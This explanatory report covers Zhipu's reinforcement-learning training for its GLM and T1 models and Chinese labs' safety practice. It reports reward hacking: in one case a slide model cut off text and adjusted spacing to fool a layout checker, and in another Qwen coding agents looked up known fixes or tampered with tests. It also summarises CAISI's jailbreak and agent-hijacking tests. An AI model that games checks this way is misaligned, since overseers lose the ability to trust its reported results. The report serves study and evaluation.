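The team first trained the model on examples of trial and error. They had several language models attempt each problem, then prompted a model to explain the mistakes in wrong attempts and verify the correct ones. A model then combined the attempts and comments into one long solution that includes mistakes and their corrections. This supervised stage used about 12,000 problems.

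For reinforcement learning, the team kept 30,000 problems that a model could solve, but in fewer than 30% of its attempts. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, according to the paper's appendix. The main text doesn't specify whether the reward comes from a reward model or from checking the answer. A language model compares each answer with the known one, which allows for differences in wording, but it doesn't judge the quality of the reasoning. The paper describes trained reward models as generally considered superior, but reports that checking answers worked well and helped to avoid reward hacking.

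The policy writes 64 answers to each problem, which matters most for hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, four attempts have a 19% chance of including a correct answer, while 64 attempts have a 96% chance. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other 63. If four answers are correct, each gets an advantage of 1 − 3/63, or 0.95, and each wrong one gets −0.06. The team had recommended four or eight answers in an earlier study. In T1, using 64 answers raised the 14B model's score on the science test GPQA by about six points, compared with about three points for four answers.

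Two other changes make the answers more varied. The first is a high sampling temperature, which raises the probability of unlikely tokens. The team chose a temperature of 1.2, which changes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 for two tokens to 0.86 and 0.14. The 14B model scored 29.3 on AIME at this temperature, compared with 19.1 at 0.9 and 24.3 at 1.3. Training at 1.0 or below often collapsed within a few steps. The second change is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several tokens.

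Because so much freedom can produce nonsense, the team gave a reward of −1 to answers that were repetitive, too long, or garbled, for example by mixing languages. A readable wrong answer still got 0. In a test with the 14B model, removing this penalty made little difference at first. But by step 120, 16.3% of answers exceeded the length limit without the penalty, compared with 1.6% with it, and accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 76.4% instead of 81.2%.

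### What a moving reference gives up

ChatGLM's KL penalty had compared the policy with a fixed reference model. In T1, the reference follows the policy:

new reference = α × old reference + (1 − α) × current policy

The formula applies to the models' parameters. Suppose α is 0.99 and each training step moves the policy one unit in the same direction. After 1,000 steps, the policy is 1,000 units from where it started but only 99 from the reference. The penalty still limits how fast the policy changes, but no longer how far it can move from its starting point. DeepSeek did something similar by replacing its reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

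This gives the policy room to develop ways of reasoning that were rare after supervised fine-tuning. It is also less risky when rewards come from checked answers than from a learned reward model, because checked answers leave fewer errors to exploit. But a moving reference gives up much of the protection against capability forgetting, which had left ChatGLM sometimes unable to give its name or produce valid JSON, because a habit that fades slowly from the policy also fades from the reference. The T1 tests cover only mathematics and science, so they don't show whether the models kept their other abilities.

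### How much T1 improved

These are the AIME 2024 scores, in per cent. Leading models have since all but solved tests of this kind.

| Starting model | Developer's chat version | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1.7 | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.7 | 10.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6 | 24.9 | 50.6 |

Reinforcement learning doubled the 32B model's score to 50.0, level with Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, QwQ-32B-preview. The group's own GLM-4-9B gained only about five points. DeepSeek similarly found that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve its smallest models on AIME, and concluded that the method needs a capable model to start from.

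This reverses the pattern in *Does RLHF Scale?*, where larger policies gained less. A checkable reward may explain the difference, since it doesn't become less accurate as the policy improves. But three models from two families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. The 32B model also gained slightly less on MATH than the 14B model did.

DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 47.0 on AIME, close to T1's best score of 50.6. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same model on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it scored 72.6, so for a model of this size, imitating a stronger one worked much better than exploring.

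### Longer reasoning and lucky answers

The T1 team also studied inference scaling, the improvement that comes from using more computing power when a model answers. They cut off the 32B model's reasoning at different points, from 10% to 100% of its length, and had the original Qwen model write a final answer from each portion. On AIME, accuracy rose from 24% to 50% as that model received more of the reasoning.

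The later parts of the reasoning are therefore useful, though forcing the model to continue past its natural end may not help further. A second test limited the length of the reasoning at different stages of training. The model gained little from a higher limit after SFT or after 30% of the reinforcement learning. By the end of training, a higher limit raised its AIME score from 30% to 50%. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught it to use the extra length.

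The T1 paper's showcase solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The AIME problem asks for the smallest sphere that can contain every rectangular box with a surface area of 54 and a volume of 23. The sphere has to fit the box with the longest diagonal, but T1 looks for the shortest. It finds two candidate boxes and then, contrary to its own goal, calculates the radius from the one with the longer diagonal. The problem requires that box, so T1 gets the correct answer, 721. The paper presents the solution as an example of careful verification. In training, it would have earned the full reward of 1 despite the wrong goal.

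## Alignment practice at Zhipu and other Chinese laboratories

"Alignment" can mean that a model does what its users want, or that it doesn't cause serious harm, whether by helping someone misuse it or by pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The GLM-5 team uses the first sense when it calls its last stage of reinforcement learning "human-style alignment". The two aims can conflict, since a model that follows every instruction will also help with a cyberattack. Zhipu has published detailed work on doing what users want and much less on preventing serious harm.

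### Rewards in GLM-5

*GLM-5* describes reinforcement learning after SFT, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation. Answers to reasoning problems were scored as right or wrong, as in T1. The team chose problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but stronger models could solve. For agent tasks, it built more than 10,000 software environments with tests that check whether the model made the requested change.

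Most conversational replies can't be checked by running a test, so the third stage combines three kinds of reward. Fixed rules are precise but can check only simple requirements, such as a word limit. Outcome reward models are consistent but easier for the model being trained to exploit. Generative reward models, which are language models that write an assessment or a score, are harder to exploit but less consistent. The team doesn't report how it weighted the three or what happened without one of them, so it is hard to tell how much combining them helps.

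The team also used answers written by human experts as "anchors" for style and quality, because models that learn only from model-written answers tend to become wordy and formulaic. In ChatGLM's training, by contrast, a model wrote the reference answers. The GLM-5 report doesn't specify whether the human answers were examples to imitate or a standard for scoring.

A model can exploit even a reward that a program calculates. When the team trained a model to make slides, a program rendered each slide and measured its layout. The model learned to score well without improving the slides, by cutting off text that didn't fit and manipulating the spacing. The team then changed the rendering program to prevent this. People preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons.

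### Distillation against forgetting

ChatGLM's developers had countered capability forgetting with human-annotated examples of particular tasks. The GLM-5 team instead added a final stage in which saved copies of the model from earlier stages act as teachers. The current model writes an answer, and each token gets the advantage

log( teacher's probability / current model's probability )

Suppose a teacher gives a required JSON bracket a probability of 0.99 and the current model gives it 0.80. If the model writes the bracket, the advantage is 0.21. If it instead writes a wrong token, which the teacher gives 0.01 and the model gives 0.20, the advantage is −3.0. Training therefore pushes the model back towards the teacher's behaviour without anyone having to list that behaviour in advance.

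The prompts come from the teachers' own reinforcement learning, so this stage does little to preserve behaviors that those prompts rarely elicit. These could include refusals, if few of the prompts are harmful requests. The report gives no scores from before and after distillation.

### Training on one attempt at a time

An agent fixing a bug may run commands and read their output hundreds of times, and some attempts take far longer than others. GRPO can't score any attempt until the whole group has finished. If seven of eight attempts take ten minutes and the eighth takes two hours, the seven wait 110 minutes while the policy keeps learning from other tasks, so they come from an outdated policy by the time training uses them. When an environment failed, the GLM-5 team discarded the attempt and repeated others from the group to fill the gap, or dropped the whole group if half or fewer were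 left.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the groups with a single attempt at each task. Its method, SAO, can train on each attempt as soon as it ends. Dong is the last of the paper's four authors, and Hou and Li did the work as interns at Z.ai.

SAO has no other attempts to compare against, so it brings back PPO's value model. The team updates the value model twice for every policy update so that its estimates keep up with the policy. They also freeze its attention layers, where training was least stable. When calculating advantages, they skip text that the environment produced, such as error messages, because the policy didn't write it.

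SAO also changes how training limits each update. It uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. If the token has a positive advantage, ordinary PPO drops it from the update when this ratio is too high, but keeps it when the ratio is very low. SAO drops it in both cases. In the software experiments, SAO kept only tokens with ratios between 0.2 and 4. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.05 has a ratio of 0.1, so SAO drops it even if the attempt succeeded. GLM-5 already used this two-sided clipping, but with groups.

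The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model than GLM-5. AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME are mathematics tests, and SWE-bench Verified consists of about 500 real software problems. The scores are percentages:

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | not reported |
| GRPO with two-sided clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 | 27.0 |
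| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 29.8 |

In mathematics, most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO came with the new clipping. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while both methods with the new clipping kept improving for much longer. On SWE-bench, using single attempts and a value model added 2.8 points, or about 14 problems. The paper mentions repeated test runs only for mathematics, so some of the SWE-bench difference could be chance.

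The value model matters. When the team replaced it with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, the AIME score was 79.8, no better than before reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues report that Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, but they give no results for that model.

They also tested SAO on changing preferences. GLM-4.7 judged pieces of writing and rewarded first a cute style, then a melodramatic one, and then a classical one, and the policy adapted to each change. In principle, a chatbot could learn continuously from its users this way. The paper warns that this would need stronger safeguards, monitoring and a privacy review, and that the method could make it easier to train models for harmful purposes. T1's impact statement, by comparison, did not single out any consequences for society.

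### What Zhipu shares with DeepSeek and Qwen

Much of this approach is common to Chinese laboratories. GRPO came from DeepSeek, which also relied mainly on checkable rewards for its R1 reasoning model. The GLM-5 report cites Alibaba's Qwen3 and a model from Xiaomi among its sources for distillation. The human-written anchors look more like Zhipu's own choice, and the GLM-5 report calls them "distinctive". SAO also returns to single attempts, departing from the group comparisons that DeepSeek made popular.

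Alibaba's Qwen team has looked more closely at the weaknesses of checkable rewards for programming. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), it argues that tests only approximate what a user wants. The instructions for some of its training tasks referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests required the model to reproduce a typo.

A policy can also pass fair tests by cheating. The Qwen team had removed later changes from each project's history to keep the model from looking up the fix, but 4.3% of attempts retrieved some form of the solution. Of those, 72% passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47% of the time, so that form of cheating wasn't helping.

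The team responded by filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring what the model did during each attempt. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both figures cover the same tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a laboratory that tracked only the pass rate would have preferred the worse model.

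Checkable rewards are less dependable in programming than in mathematics because a stronger agent can find new ways around a test. The Qwen team concludes that developers have to keep improving their checks as their models improve.

Zhipu has taken some similar precautions. For one set of its tasks, a model looks for possible shortcuts before training begins. The GLM-5 report doesn't describe monitoring the model's attempts at tasks for cheating, which would be needed to catch shortcuts nobody foresaw. Both companies also use agents to judge web pages by operating them, though Qwen uses the verdicts as rewards and Zhipu, in the GLM-5 report, uses them to evaluate finished models. Zhipu's judge agreed with human experts on 94% of 130 checks.

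### Safety testing in the GLM reports

Two later reports include the kind of safety test that the ChatGLM preference study lacked. The June 2024 report on GLM-4, by Dong and many co-authors, has a "Safety and Risks" section and states a commitment to making the model "safe, responsible, and unbiased". On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, GLM-4 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The team used a Chinese question set that omits highly sensitive questions, because some companies' services block them.

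*GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that the model scored 89.87 on SafetyBench, close to the 89.71 of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but acknowledges that it needs to improve on unfairness and bias. SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, illegal activities and mental health. Choosing the safe answer shows only that a model can recognize it. The model might still give dangerous instructions when asked, or take a harmful action as an agent.

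The GLM-5 report contains no safety evaluation. Its aims for general conversation are correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks, and the errors it lists don't include harmful content. On CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can work with real security vulnerabilities, GLM-5 scored 43.2, up from 23.5 for GLM-4.7. The report presents this as progress in programming, but the same ability could help an attacker.

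Zhipu may still have tested or trained GLM-5 for safety without reporting it publicly. The best evidence that the company does some safety work is an outside test of a later model, GLM-5.2.

### An American government test of GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

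CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. The model refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A model with no safety training would be unlikely to do this, although the test doesn't show how GLM-5.2 learned to refuse.

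However, the model never refused on ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. These tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, and security researchers do similar work for legitimate reasons, but an attacker can also leave out the purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The comparison isn't quite equal, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might add to its service, while the American models had their companies' additional safeguards switched on. It is still reasonable for judging the risk to the public, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters. Users can also remove the model's own tendency to refuse.

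The results were better for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. None of 31 public attacks worked. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new ones, and GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open models but not as long as the American closed ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards or hijacking for this model.

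### Commitments and grades

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Zhipu had still not published a framework more than a year after that deadline.

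Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai came fifth with a D−, or 0.88 on a scale where an A is 4.0. It had received a D, or 1.12, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Area | Z.ai's grade, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F |
| Current harms | C− |
| Safety frameworks | D− |
| Existential safety | F |
| Governance and accountability | F |
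| Information sharing | D |

The reviewers criticized Z.ai for having no clear governance structure or channel for whistleblowers, and called its reliance on government guidance about the most extreme risks "complete passivity". But they credited it with a dedicated safety team, some safety research built into its products, and arrangements for responding to incidents. Z.ai denies American allegations that it supports the Chinese military.

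The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. An F for risk assessment therefore means that reviewers saw little evidence of testing, though some testing may have gone unpublished. An unpublished framework, however, would still break the promise, which included publishing it.

Other Chinese companies' records differ from Zhipu's. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Alibaba's overall score was almost the same, at 0.87, but reviewers praised it for disclosing its models' tendencies towards misaligned behaviour. DeepSeek received an F, as did the American company xAI and France's Mistral.

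### Chinese rules and the newest models

Chinese companies also have legal duties that wouldn't appear in a voluntary framework. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public there. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures ban content such as incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism and ethnic discrimination. They don't themselves require tests of whether a model can develop cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon.

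Zhipu's newest releases make such tests more important. TechNode reported that GLM-5.3, from August 2026, focused partly on cybersecurity. On 23 November, Zhipu opened GLM-5.4 to all subscribers to its coding service. It said that outside developers would get API access after a safety assessment and that it planned to release the weights "responsibly", according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). In the announcement, Zhipu didn't specify what the assessment covers, and subscribers could use the model before it was complete.

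GLM-5.5 may follow in December with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the current base model, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*. If Zhipu releases the weights, it won't be able to take them back, even if someone later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability.
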